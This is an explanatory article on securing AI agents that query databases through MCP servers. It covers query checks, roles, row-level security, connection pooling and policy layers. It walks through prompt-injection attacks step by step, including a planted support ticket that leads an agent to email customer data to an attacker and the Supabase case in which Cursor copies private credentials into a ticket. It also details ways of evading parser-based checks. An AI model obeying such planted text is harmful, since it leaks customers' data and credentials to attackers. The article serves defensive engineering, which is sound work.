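Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* illustrates this with Anthropic's example server for SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. The server pasted input directly into SQL commands, as the bookshop's old account page did. Trend Micro imagines a company that stores support tickets through this server. New tickets are "pending" until a safety check scans them for prompt injection. They then become "open", and an agent with access to email and customer data works through them.

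The attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker submits a ticket whose text closes the SQL command early and adds a second ticket, already marked "open". The second ticket contains instructions for the agent.
2. A support engineer asks the agent to deal with the open tickets, and the agent reads the planted one along with the rest.
3. The agent follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

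This is a constructed example, and its last step still works only if the model follows the planted instructions. The SQL injection bypasses the safety check because the second ticket never has the status "pending". With a parameterised query, the database would have stored everything the attacker typed as the text of one pending ticket. The instructions would still have been there, but the check could have found them.

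The reverse attack is also why a company should care about writes that look trivial. Suppose an attacker can insert one row despite the bookshop's read-only mode. The row may not damage the shop's records, but if it is in a table that staff and their agents trust, it can steer an agent with far more access than the support agent has.

Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on June 11, 2025. Anthropic had archived the server two weeks earlier and replied that it was a demonstration and out of scope, so no patch was planned. Anthropic had clearly labeled the code as an example not intended for production. But developers had already copied the project more than 5,000 times, and each copy needs its own repair. Trend Micro suggests placeholders for values, a fixed list of table names, and a rule that rejects any query containing a semicolon. The semicolon rule is crude because it can block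 a query over a harmless semicolon, such as one in a customer's message that the model writes directly into the query.

### What a better check needs

Most of these checks treat a query as a string of characters, but a database parses the query into a tree before running it, with a separate node for each statement, table, condition and function call. A server can also parse the query and check the tree instead of the string. A semicolon inside a book title then causes no trouble, because the parser treats it as part of a value.

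The table compares four checks on queries that the bookshop's agent might send. The second query uses a `WITH` clause, which names the result of an inner query so the outer query can use it. In Postgres, the inner query can be a `DELETE`.

| Query | First word must be `SELECT` | Denylist of write words | Parser, outer statement type only | Parser, whole tree, with allowed functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
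| `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders` | Lets it through | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| `WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *) SELECT * FROM gone` | Blocks it, along with every harmless `WITH` query | Blocks it | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| `SELECT cancel_order(17)` | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE title = 'The Last Update'` | Lets it through, correctly | Blocks it by mistake | Lets it through, correctly | Lets it through, correctly |
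| `SELECT address FROM customers` | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The check in the last column is the best of the four, but it is hard to write correctly. Three recent flaws were in programs that used a parser.

Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, used a SQL parser only to confirm that a query was a `SELECT`. It still searched the raw text for dangerous functions, such as those that read files on the database server. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760* explains that the search expected the function's name to come directly before an opening bracket. It therefore missed names in quotation marks and names followed by a comment, both of which Postgres accepts. Version 0.65.1 looks for the names in the parse tree, where these variations disappear. But it compares them with a denylist, so a dangerous function missing from the list will still get through.

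Postgres MCP Pro had a stricter design: its restricted mode parsed the query, checked function names against an allowlist, and ran the query in a read-only transaction. The news site Forkast says operators are told to use this mode in production. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates a flaw in this mode 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Functions usually appear in the `SELECT` list, but Postgres also allows them in the `FROM` clause, where a table would normally go. The parser represents functions in the `FROM` clause with a different type of node, and the program didn't check function names in those nodes. An attacker could use this to read files on the database's computer if the agent's account had permission to. The read-only transaction didn't prevent this because reading a file isn't a write.

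A third program checked the function calls in a query but missed those inside arrays and rows, which group several values. Miggo's *CVE-2026-30860* explains that an attacker could hide a dangerous function in one of these groups and go from reading files to running code on the database server.

The last of these programs skipped the parts of the tree it had no rule for. It would have been safer to reject any query containing them. A check built that way will sometimes refuse a legitimate query with an unusual construction, but users will report the problem and the developers can add a rule. If the check skips what it doesn't recognise, the developers may not learn that a rule is missing until an attacker exploits the gap.

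Together, these cases suggest that the server should parse each query by the rules of the database that will run it, since databases differ in what they accept. The server should reject anything other than a single statement, and the connection should also refuse multiple statements in case the parser makes a mistake. The server should then check the whole parse tree and allow only listed statement types, tables and functions. Every other argument that ends up in the SQL, such as a database name, needs its own check.

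Even a check that met this specification would have gaps, partly because a function's name doesn't reveal what the function does. The bookshop might allow `order_status`, which only reads, and a developer might later change it to also record each lookup in a table. The unchanged allowlist would let those writes through. Some Postgres functions also run with their creator's permissions instead of the calling account's. Navigator's *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check* reviewed the code of several database servers and found that such functions could bypass the check even in the one server that parsed its queries.

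Inspecting the SQL can also miss queries that take too long to run. A query that pairs every row of one huge table with every row of another, like the one that stalled LAMBDA, contains nothing forbidden. A time limit on queries defends against this better than any inspection of the SQL.

The most important gap for the bookshop is in the last row of the table. A read-only tool is meant to allow reading addresses from `customers`, and the agent may need that table to tell customer 5 where a parcel is going. The shop could require every query to filter by customer number, but a query with customer 6's number would also satisfy that rule. To tell the two customers apart, something has to compare the number with the login session, which isn't in the query.

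## What can the database enforce whatever the model asks for?

The database itself can check each row against the login session, as long as the shop's software passes it the logged-in customer's number. It can also reject writes without interpreting the query's wording. If the shop sets up these controls correctly, they apply to any SQL that arrives, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

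### Roles, grants and views

A database role is an account with its own permissions, and a grant gives a role one of those permissions. The bookshop's agent has so far used an account that can read and change all three tables. The shop could create a separate role for it:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, email, address) ON customers TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, title, status) ON orders TO support_agent;
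```

The new role can read three columns in each of two tables. It cannot change anything or read `support_tickets`. If the model writes `DELETE FROM orders`, Postgres returns a "permission denied" error. The `COMMIT` trick that worked against Anthropic's example server fails here because ending a read-only transaction gives the role no new permissions.

The website keeps its own database role because it still has to record orders and update addresses. Pedro and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with one open connection for the chatbot and another for the rest of the application.

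Grants can cover single columns, as above. In an example from *Row Security Policies*, a chapter of the official PostgreSQL manual, ordinary users may read every column of a table except the password hashes. A query for every column fails, so users must list only columns they are permitted to read. The bookshop's agent would likewise get an error for `SELECT * FROM customers` and would have to name the columns it needs.

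AWS warns against connecting an agent as a superuser or as the main administrator of a database cluster. Those accounts can read stored credentials, end other users' sessions and ignore row-level security. AWS also suggests making transactions read-only by default for a role that only needs to read. This is weaker protection than not granting the role write privileges, since a session can switch the default off.

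Postgres lets every role call a new function unless the developer withdraws that permission. Most functions run with the caller's permissions, so `SELECT cancel_order(17)` would fail for the new role when the function tried to change `orders`. But if the developer set the function to run with its creator's permissions, the cancellation would succeed. The shop should check which of its functions work that way and stop the agent's role from calling them.

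A view offers finer control over what the agent can read. It is a stored query that other queries can use like a table. In Oracle's example about expense claims, a view shows bank account numbers to finance staff and the word "MASKED" to everyone else. The agent's account can read the view but has no grant on the table behind it. The bookshop could use a view to show the agent only the town from each address, if that is enough to answer questions about parcels.

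Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security Footguns* warns that a view created by a privileged role runs with that role's rights, so it can return rows that the agent's role could not read directly. Postgres 15 and later have a `security_invoker` option that makes a view use the permissions of whoever queries it.

### Limiting a query to one customer's rows

The grants above still let the agent read every customer's email address. Telling the model to add a condition on the customer number to each query isn't enough, because models don't follow such rules reliably. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) includes a small test of this with 298 cases, each pairing a question with a role that could access only some rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a violation rate of 2.8%, compared with 50.3% for DeepSeek-Coder, an open model. The questions came from an ordinary test set, so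 these violations happened without anyone attacking the models.

Row-level security puts the condition in the database. The developer attaches a policy to the table, and Postgres applies it to each row:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_row ON customers TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

Here `app.customer_id` is a setting on the database connection. The shop's server fills it with the logged-in customer's number before it runs the model's query. If customer 5 has logged in, the same queries now give different results:

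| Query the model writes | Before the policy | With the policy, for customer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT email FROM customers` | Every customer's email | Customer 5's email |
| `SELECT email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 6` | Customer 6's email | No rows |
| `SELECT email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 5 OR '1'='1'` | Every customer's email | Customer 5's email |

The last query returns no extra rows because Postgres applies the policy separately from the query's own `WHERE` clause. A condition that is always true can only select from the rows the policy allows.

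Policies can cover writes too. If the shop later lets the agent update addresses, the same policy will limit it to customer 5's row, and an attempt to change customer 6's address will change zero rows without an error. When a table has row-level security, a role with no policy can't see any rows, so the shop also has to write a policy for the website's own role, or the website won't be able to read any customer records.

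According to PostgreSQL's documentation, row policies don't apply to superusers or to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. They also don't apply to the table's owner, unless the owner opts in. It's easy to mistakenly test the policies from an administrator's account, where they never apply, so Bytebase recommends testing as the role that the application uses. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, isn't subject to row policies and needs its own permission.

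Errors can also leak information. Suppose the shop requires every email address to be unique and lets the agent change customer 5's. If customer 5 asks to switch to a neighbour's email address and the database reports a duplicate, customer 5 learns that the neighbour shops there. Postgres has to check against all rows to enforce uniqueness, including rows the policy hides.

Pedro and colleagues did something similar outside the database. They wrote a parser that replaces each protected table in the model's query with a smaller query. Applied to customer 5, it would turn `SELECT email FROM customers` into this:

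```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 5
) AS customers_alias
```

Whatever the outer query contains, it works only on customer 5's row. Query rewriting is useful if the database has no row-level security or the developer can't change its settings. However, the rewriting program has to find every mention of a protected table, including those inside subqueries and unusual constructions. The same difficulty caused the flaws in parser-based read-only checks. Row-level security avoids it because the database both applies the condition and runs the query, using the same interpretation of the query for both.

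### Where the customer number comes from

Row-level security protects customer 6 only if `app.customer_id` holds the logged-in customer's number. The shop's server can get this number from the login session, which the website created after checking customer 5's password. The server should never take the number from a tool call argument, because the model writes those arguments from the conversation, and anyone whose text is in the conversation can influence them. On the job site, a user got user 2's data just by claiming to be user 2.

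If a tool accepts any SQL, the customer number can again depend on what the model writes. In Postgres, any role can change a custom setting like `app.customer_id`, so the model could write a query that sets it to 6 and then reads the table. The shop can avoid this by writing the queries itself and letting the model supply only values. If the model must write its own SQL, the shop needs either a strict query check that blocks changes to settings or a form of identity that a query cannot change.

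One such form is a separate database login for each customer, with a policy that compares rows with the login name. This is hard to run at scale because every customer needs a separate connection. PlanetScale, a database hosting company, suggests that a database gets crowded at around a hundred direct connections.

Inside a company, the server can pass on an employee's existing login. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a server that exchanges the employee's login token for a database token and then connects as that employee. The database applies the employee's permissions and logs the employee's name. With an ordinary service account, it would log only which application ran the query. Using employee logins suits a support team with company accounts better than the bookshop's customers, who have no identity in the database.

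In Oracle's expense-claims example, all users share one database account, but the MCP server also passes the signed-in user's name to the database, where a row policy uses it to limit what each user sees. When three people ask the agent which claims they can see, the tool runs the same SQL each time. An employee gets her own claim, her manager gets the two waiting for his approval, and a finance user gets all three with the bank details. Someone missing from the list of roles gets nothing. The query is fixed in advance, so the model cannot change the name.

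### How a shared connection can mix up two customers

Opening a database connection takes time and memory, so many sites keep a small pool of open connections and lend them out. PgBouncer is a widely used program that does this for Postgres. In its transaction mode, it lends a connection for one transaction at a time, so two commands from the same customer may travel over different connections. The bookshop could then have this accident:

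1. Customer 5 asks about a parcel. The server sends `SET app.customer_id = '5'` over connection A, and the setting stays there after the request ends.
2. Customer 6 asks a question. The server sends `SET app.customer_id = '6'`, but PgBouncer happens to use connection B.
3. The server sends customer 6's query, and PgBouncer uses connection A. Postgres applies the policy for customer 5 and returns customer 5's rows to customer 6.

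Nobody attacked anything, and the policy was correct. Vivek, whose company builds reporting tools that many customers share, calls this the most common mistake he sees in separating customers' data. According to PgBouncer's feature list, `SET` never works safely in transaction mode. A recent PgBouncer release, 1.26.0, tracks more settings for each client, according to its changelog, but only those that Postgres reports automatically, which excludes custom settings like `app.customer_id`.

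The fix is to put the setting and the query in one transaction and use `SET LOCAL`, which lasts only until the transaction ends:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '5';
SELECT email FROM customers;
COMMIT;
```

PgBouncer has to keep a transaction on one connection, so the number and the query stay together on that connection. If the server doesn't set the number, the policy above makes the query fail instead of returning everyone's rows.

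Caches can cause a similar mix-up. If a server stores one user's answer to "show my orders" and reuses it for the next person who asks, the database never applies its policy to the second request. Microsoft's server won't start if its configuration combines cached responses with per-user logins.

### Queries written in advance

For most of what customers ask a bookshop, the model doesn't need to write SQL. The shop can instead use the narrower `get_orders` tool, with a parameterised query like this one as its template:

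```sql
SELECT title, status FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :customer_from_session
  AND title = :title_from_model
```

The model supplies a title, and the server supplies the customer number. The model cannot see or change the customer number, so persuading it that customer 5 is customer 6 does not change that number. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* documents a ready-made version of this for Google's database tools, in which the developer ties an input such as a user ID to a field in the login token.

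A template also prevents the model from changing settings, because the model has nowhere to put a `SET` command. The shop can still use the restricted role and the row policy in case a developer leaves the customer number out of a template.

An agent that answers only the questions its templates cover is probably enough for a shop, which can add templates as new questions come up. Data analysts ask new questions all day, so their agent usually needs to write its own SQL, and its safety depends much more on the database role and the row policies.

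### Four defences against seven attacks

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences by repeating their seven attacks on the open-source bookshop application, using GPT-3.5. The first two were database permissions and query rewriting. The third was preloading, in which the application puts the user's own data in the prompt at the start so that the model doesn't need to query for it. The fourth was a guard, a second model that reads the rows the database returns and stops the process if they seem to contain an attack.

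| Attack | Permissions | Query rewriting | Preloading | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, no rule in the prompt | Stopped | | | |
| Change another user's record | Stopped | | | |
| Read out the users table | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| Delete a table despite a read-only rule | Stopped | | | |
| Read another user's data despite a privacy rule | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| Change another user's answer through planted text | | | | Stopped |
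| Change a user's email address through planted text | Stopped | | | Stopped |
| **Added time per question** | Negligible | 1.87 ms | 0.7 ms | About 0.4 s |

No single defence stopped more than four attacks, but the four together stopped all seven. Permissions and rewriting together stop almost all of the attacks and add almost no time. Answering a question took 1.6 to 5.2 seconds without the guard, which added 8% to 20%. Only the guard stopped the planted text from changing another user's answer, because none of the other defences checks the text in the returned rows.

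The results for database permissions are more trustworthy than those for the guard. A role without write permission blocks every deletion, including ones the researchers never thought of. The guard's successes show only that it detected these particular attacks. Pedro and colleagues call it a partial mitigation because it is a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

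Preloading removes the model's reason to query the users table, but an attacker can still ask for that data if the agent's role can read the table, so the shop would also have to revoke that access. Preloading also makes every prompt longer and more expensive, so it works for an address and a few recent orders but not for ten years of purchases.

Pedro and colleagues describe database permissions as applying only to whole tables, so they rewrite queries to protect individual users' data. In Postgres, row-level security can do this instead, so a team that uses it can get the protections in both the "Permissions" and "Query rewriting" columns from the database itself.

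### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts Postgres databases, and its customers rely heavily on row-level security. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how an agent could expose private data from a Supabase database with row-level security enabled. Willison (2025) quotes the central part of General Analysis's report in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

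The demonstration involves a business with a support desk, much like the bookshop's. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an account of the case by a company that sells access controls for agents, three parties use the database with different roles. Customers submit tickets through a public form, under a role that can do little more than create their own tickets and messages. Support staff can read and answer tickets but cannot open sensitive tables. A developer uses Cursor, a programming assistant, which connects through Supabase's MCP server with a role named `service_role`. This role bypasses row-level security by design. The attack then goes as follows:

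1. An attacker files a ticket with a message addressed to the assistant. It asks for the contents of `integration_tokens`, a private table of access credentials, as a new message in the same ticket.
2. The developer asks Cursor to show the latest support tickets.
3. Cursor reads the attacker's message along with the others and follows it. It reads the private table and inserts the credentials into the ticket.
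4. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads them.

Cursor is a confused deputy here. The attacker's own role could not have opened the table, but the developer's assistant could.

In its September response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase says that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, but that the MCP server "may operate at a higher privilege (as was this case)". It also says that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through MCP. Supabase and its critics are both right about the facts, because Postgres followed its rules throughout and one of those rules exempts `service_role`. A developer who had written careful row policies might have assumed that they covered the assistant, but they would not have restricted it under that role.

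A narrower role would have stopped this attack, because the assistant needed to read only the ticket tables to list support tickets, not `integration_tokens`. Read-only access would have stopped it later. Willison says such attacks need private data, hostile text and a way to send the data out, and Cursor could not have put the credentials in the ticket without write access. It could still have read them, so an assistant with another outlet, such as email, might have leaked them anyway. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

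The company had also tried to make the model more careful. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any instructions in the results, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data (real customers' live data), and to use a test copy or anonymised data instead. It admits that many people who build software with AI assistants have no test copy and develop directly on the live database.

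The project page for Supabase's current server recommends a read-only mode that runs queries as a read-only Postgres user. Postgres rejects any writes, so the mode doesn't depend on a list of forbidden words. The developer has to include the option in the server's address, but addresses generated in Supabase's dashboard already contain it.

### Harm that stays within the permissions

Some attacks use only permissions the agent's role already has. A read-only role can still run a query that keeps the database busy for half an hour. Postgres lets an administrator set a query time limit for each role, but a session can raise its own limit, so if the model writes raw SQL, the server should also be able to cancel slow queries from outside the session. Vivek suggests also limiting the number of queries per customer, so that one busy session can't slow the database down for everyone. Capping the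 number of rows returned offers limited protection, because the database may do most of its work before it returns the first row.

The database also can't prevent false answers, because the false text may be in a row that the agent is allowed to read. If customer 5's agent reads a review that falsely says a book is out of print, the database has correctly returned a row that anyone may see. Row-level security can reduce the amount of hostile text that reaches the agent. If the agent can read only customer 5's own tickets, customer 9's ticket never enters the prompt. But then the agent can't tell customer 5 whether other buyers had trouble with the same e-book, and reviews can't be restricted this way because they are useful only if everyone can read them.

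Data can also leak when the user is allowed to see it and it leaves by a permitted route. The attack in *OMNI-LEAK* relied on an employee who was entitled to see the private table. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses an agent that queries databases and then writes code to analyse the results. Access rights limit what the queries can fetch, and an isolated environment limits what the code can do, but information can still leak through the analysis and the charts it produces. For example, a manager at the bookshop might ask for a sales chart to send to a publisher, and planted text might get the agent to label each point with a customer's email address. The database would not prevent this, because the manager is allowed to see the addresses and the database cannot check where the chart will be sent.

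The hardest case is an action that the agent needs for its job. Suppose the shop adds a `change_address` tool, with a fixed query and the customer number taken from the session. Customer 5 asks about a book, the agent reads a review with planted instructions, and the model calls the tool with the attacker's address. The database accepts the update because the role has permission to update addresses, the row belongs to customer 5, and the new address is an ordinary value. It has no record of whether customer 5 asked for the change. The shop could have customer 5 confirm the new address on a web page outside the conversation before sending any parcel there.

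## How does a policy layer decide whether a tool call may run?

A policy layer intercepts each tool call before it reaches the tool server, including calls to tools that never touch the database, such as email. Some products also keep a record of the agent's earlier calls. Like the database, a policy layer usually can't verify that customer 5 asked for a new address, but it can hold the call until customer 5 confirms the change.

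Microsoft released one such layer, the Agent Governance Toolkit, as free software on April 2, 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) compares agents to untrusted programs sharing a computer, and the toolkit's policy engine to the core of an operating system, which controls what each program can do.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the bookshop has installed the toolkit, and the model writes the usual parcel lookup, `SELECT title, status FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5`. The toolkit handles the call like this:

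1. It intercepts the call between the agent's MCP client and the tool server, before the query runs.
2. It identifies the agent by a cryptographic key and looks up the agent's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and drops when the agent breaks a rule.
3. It compares the tool's name and arguments with the shop's rules.
4. It allows the call, denies it, or holds it until a person approves it.
5. If it allows the call, the tool server runs the query.
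6. It scans the returned rows for planted instructions and private data before the model reads them.
7. It logs the attempt and the decision. Each log entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.

The key identifies the agent, not the customer. That helps a company whose agents all share one set of credentials, but the bookshop uses a single support agent to serve all its customers. The shop therefore has to take customer 5's number from the login session and pass it to the rules with the call. In AgentCore Policy, a competing product from AWS, the rules can use identity details from the login token sent with each request.

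According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action worked. If the agent tries to change customer 6's address and the database's row policy blocks the update without raising an error, the log will still show an allowed address change.

Checking a tool call against the policy adds little delay compared with the second or more a model takes to write its next step. Microsoft puts the time to evaluate the rules at under 0.1 milliseconds per call, or 5 to 50 milliseconds when separate agents have to verify each other over a network.

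Microsoft later added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for defining which policy to apply at which point in the agent's loop. General policy languages don't represent that loop, so developers had been rewriting the same checks for each agent framework. The specification defines eight points: when the agent starts, when the user's message arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, when the agent replies, and when it shuts down. At each point, a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. Microsoft demonstrates it with an email agent whose policy denies messages to outside recipients. The same policy file gives the same verdict in Python and JavaScript programs.

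### Rules, patterns and guesses about intent

Developers can write the toolkit's rules in YAML, Rego or Cedar. In YAML, a plain settings format, a rule is a few labelled lines. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, and Cedar is an open-source language that AWS designed for permissions. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* gives a typical Cedar rule, which permits a refund if the user's role is `refund-agent` and the amount is under 200. Unlike a model following instructions, a rule like this always produces the same result for the same input.

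But the rule needs a field to check. Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a copy of the project's front page, includes a sample policy that denies any action of type `drop`, `delete` or `truncate`. This policy works for a tool that takes the action and the table as separate arguments. The bookshop's `execute_sql` takes a single string of SQL, so the policy layer has to inspect that string to determine what the call does.

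*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community site, describes a toolkit that offers two ways to decide whether a tool call may run. The first is pattern matching. The toolkit includes sample patterns for SQL injection, prompt injection and attempts to gain extra privileges, but the post warns that users must review and adapt them before production and should not treat any built-in set as complete. The second is a classifier that is meant to recognise a dangerous goal however the agent phrases it. If it labels a call as destroying data, leaking data or gaining privileges, the toolkit can block the call, send it to a person or lower the agent's trust level. The classifier can miss dangerous calls and flag safe ones.

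AWS has also combined the two approaches. AgentCore Policy can now use AWS's content filters alongside its Cedar rules, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026).

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a research system that relies more on patterns. Aegis extracts all text from a call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and searches it for 22 patterns in seven categories, including SQL injection and attempts to read password files. It then applies the operator's own policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for review. Aegis gives the content of the arguments more weight than the tool's name, so a harmless name alone can't get a dangerous call through.

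In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, including 11 SQL injections and 11 prompt injections, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. However, the researchers drew the attacks from published techniques, which Aegis's patterns also target. The perfect score therefore shows that the patterns catch the kinds of attacks they were designed to catch. It is little evidence that they would stop an attacker who reads the open-source patterns and writes something different. The researchers acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

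Aegis also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were SQL queries with an `OR` in the `WHERE` clause. On the bookshop's old account page, an `OR` typed into the username box was a good sign of an attack, because no legitimate username would contain one. But an agent writes whole queries, where `OR` is normal, for example to find orders that are late or lost.

### Five calls at the bookshop

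Suppose the shop gives its agent a second tool, `send_email`, so that customers can send gift receipts to friends. The shop writes the policy below in a simplified format that is not specific to any product.

```yaml
default: deny

rules:
  - name: look-things-up
    tool: execute_sql
    allow_if:
      statement: one SELECT, with no writes nested inside it
      tables: [orders, customers, reviews]
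      functions: [count, max]

  - name: send-receipts
    tool: send_email
    allow_if:
      emails_this_session: fewer than 3

  - name: check-before-sending-personal-data
    tool: send_email
    ask_customer_if:
      earlier_query_read: customers
      recipient_is_not: the logged-in customer
```

If several rules apply, the policy uses the strictest one. The database still limits the agent to customer 5's rows. The table compares how this policy and simpler kinds of rule handle five calls.

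| Call | Rule on the tool's name | Denylist of words | Parsed query with allowlists | The full policy, with session history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT title, status FROM orders` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| `DROP TABLE orders` | Allows, wrongly | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE title = 'Delete Me'` | Allows | Denies, wrongly | Allows | Allows |
| `SELECT cancel_order(17)` | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Denies | Denies |
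| A query that reads customer 5's address, then an email containing it to a stranger | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Asks customer 5 |

Parsing the query works best on the four single calls, as it did for read-only checks. But YAML, Rego and Cedar don't parse SQL, so the shop has to run a parser first and pass its findings to the rules. The Agent Control Specification supports this by letting other programs attach evidence to a call before the policy engine evaluates it.

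The leak in the last row could start with a review where customer 9 has planted instructions. Customer 5 asks whether the book is any good and where a parcel is going. The agent reads the review and the address, then emails the address to customer 9. The shop permits both the query and the email, so a rule that checks only one of them won't block the leak. The full policy holds the email because the recipient isn't customer 5 and the session record shows that the agent has read `customers`. It then asks customer 5 for approval on a web page outside the conversation.

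This rule also holds some harmless emails. If customer 5 asks where a parcel is going and then sends a gift receipt to a friend, the policy will hold the receipt, because it checks whether the agent has read the address but not whether the email contains it. A shop that didn't offer gift receipts could allow emails only to the customer's own email address, which would prevent the leak without any session history. It's usually worth looking for a narrow rule like this before writing one that depends on earlier calls.

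### Microsoft's test with 60 prompts

Microsoft argues that instructions in the prompt are not enough, citing an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. An agent with only safety instructions broke the policy at a rate of 26.67%. *Benchmark*, the file in Microsoft's repository that documents the test, reports 12 violations, so the rate applies to the 45 adversarial prompts.

The 45 adversarial prompts came in three groups of 15: direct commands, such as dropping a table; jailbreaks and prompt injections; and appeals to false authority or a made-up emergency. The valid requests included read-only queries and directory listings. With the policy layer on, none of the adversarial prompts succeeded and all 15 valid requests still worked.

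The test probably didn't involve a real model. The file says the agent with safety instructions "simulates an LLM", and its average response took 0.02 milliseconds, which is thousands of times too fast for a language model. The file also lists the agent's expected behaviour, such as catching about 80% of direct commands but only about 30% of jailbreaks. So the 26.67% seems to reflect the programmers' assumptions about models rather than a measurement.

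The policy layer's perfect score isn't surprising either. Its rules permitted only `SELECT` queries and reading files from one folder, so they would stop a request to drop a table. The result confirms that the software applies its rules in simple cases.

Even with a real model, 45 prompts would be too few for a precise figure. If the prompts were a random sample of attacks, 12 violations would be consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 41%, and zero violations with a rate of up to about 7%. Pedro and colleagues provide better evidence that prompt instructions are a weak barrier, because they got past such instructions on real models. The later front page supports the same conclusion with published jailbreak research.

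### Harm spread over several calls

Microsoft's toolkit was not built to catch attacks like the leak by email. In Microsoft's example, a policy allows an agent to read a database and to post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent posts the customer list in a public channel. The toolkit checks each call separately, so it doesn't connect the two. Microsoft suggests capping the number of calls and searching outgoing messages for patterns that look like personal data. Neither would have reliably stopped the bookshop's leak, because the leak takes only two calls and a street address is hard to describe as a pattern.

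In April 2026, Microsoft planned to add policies that cover whole sequences of calls, and a step in which the agent declares its plan for the policy engine to check before the agent acts. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review of releases up to version 4.1.0, still lists the gap. The Agent Control Specification narrows it somewhat by letting a policy take earlier calls into account if the program running the agent supplies them with each check. The shop's developers have to keep that record and write the rules for it.

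AWS has gone further with AgentCore Policy, which runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. It has been generally available since March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). At first it also judged each call separately. This missed problems such as an agent approving and denying the same insurance claim within seconds, an example from an AWS post republished as HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

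In August, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. The gateway records each call in a session and its outcome. A rule can then depend on whether something happened in the last hour, how many times it happened, or the total of the amounts. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the previous hour. Another AWS rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned.

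The bookshop could protect its `change_address` tool in the same way. A second tool, `confirm_address`, would show customer 5 the proposed address on a web page and return the customer's answer. The policy would then permit the change only if customer 5 had confirmed that exact address in the last ten minutes. Planted text could still make the model call either tool, but it couldn't provide the customer's confirmation.

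Rules about sequences of tool calls are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a policy that caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000. The agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has finished yet. Changing one word in the rule makes it add up requested transfers instead, and it then denies the third.

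Dogwood also gives up some of Cedar's advantages. AWS's tools for mathematically proving properties of a set of Cedar rules don't work on rules that look back in time. The history covers only one session, and the program calling the gateway chooses the session's ID. If the bookshop limits the agent to three emails per session, customer 5 may be able to get around the limit by starting a new session. The shop could tie the ID to the login, or count emails in its own database.

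### Who writes the rules

A policy layer enforces whatever rules it has, including bad ones. To change a rule in Microsoft's toolkit, someone has to edit a file, run the tests and deploy it. Rubinlake points out that this makes policy a job for developers, and the legal and security staff who know what the rules should be have to wait for them.

AWS lets people describe a rule in plain English, which a model turns into Cedar. The service then checks that the rule fits the tools and warns if it appears to allow too much or too little. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer AWS service, Greenlight, in which a model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Mathematical checks then flag rules that conflict, as well as routes to resources the agent should not reach. Before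 accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

One early user, the mortgage software company LoanLogics, has to check its agents against thousands of policies from agencies, investors and banks. People probably couldn't write that many rules by hand. But the mathematical checks can only compare the rules with each other and with the access that staff have approved. If the bookshop's procedures never mention gift receipts, the model may draft a policy that is consistent but blocks them all. Reviewing recorded calls would probably reveal that mistake, but not a missing rule against an attack that hasn't happened yet.

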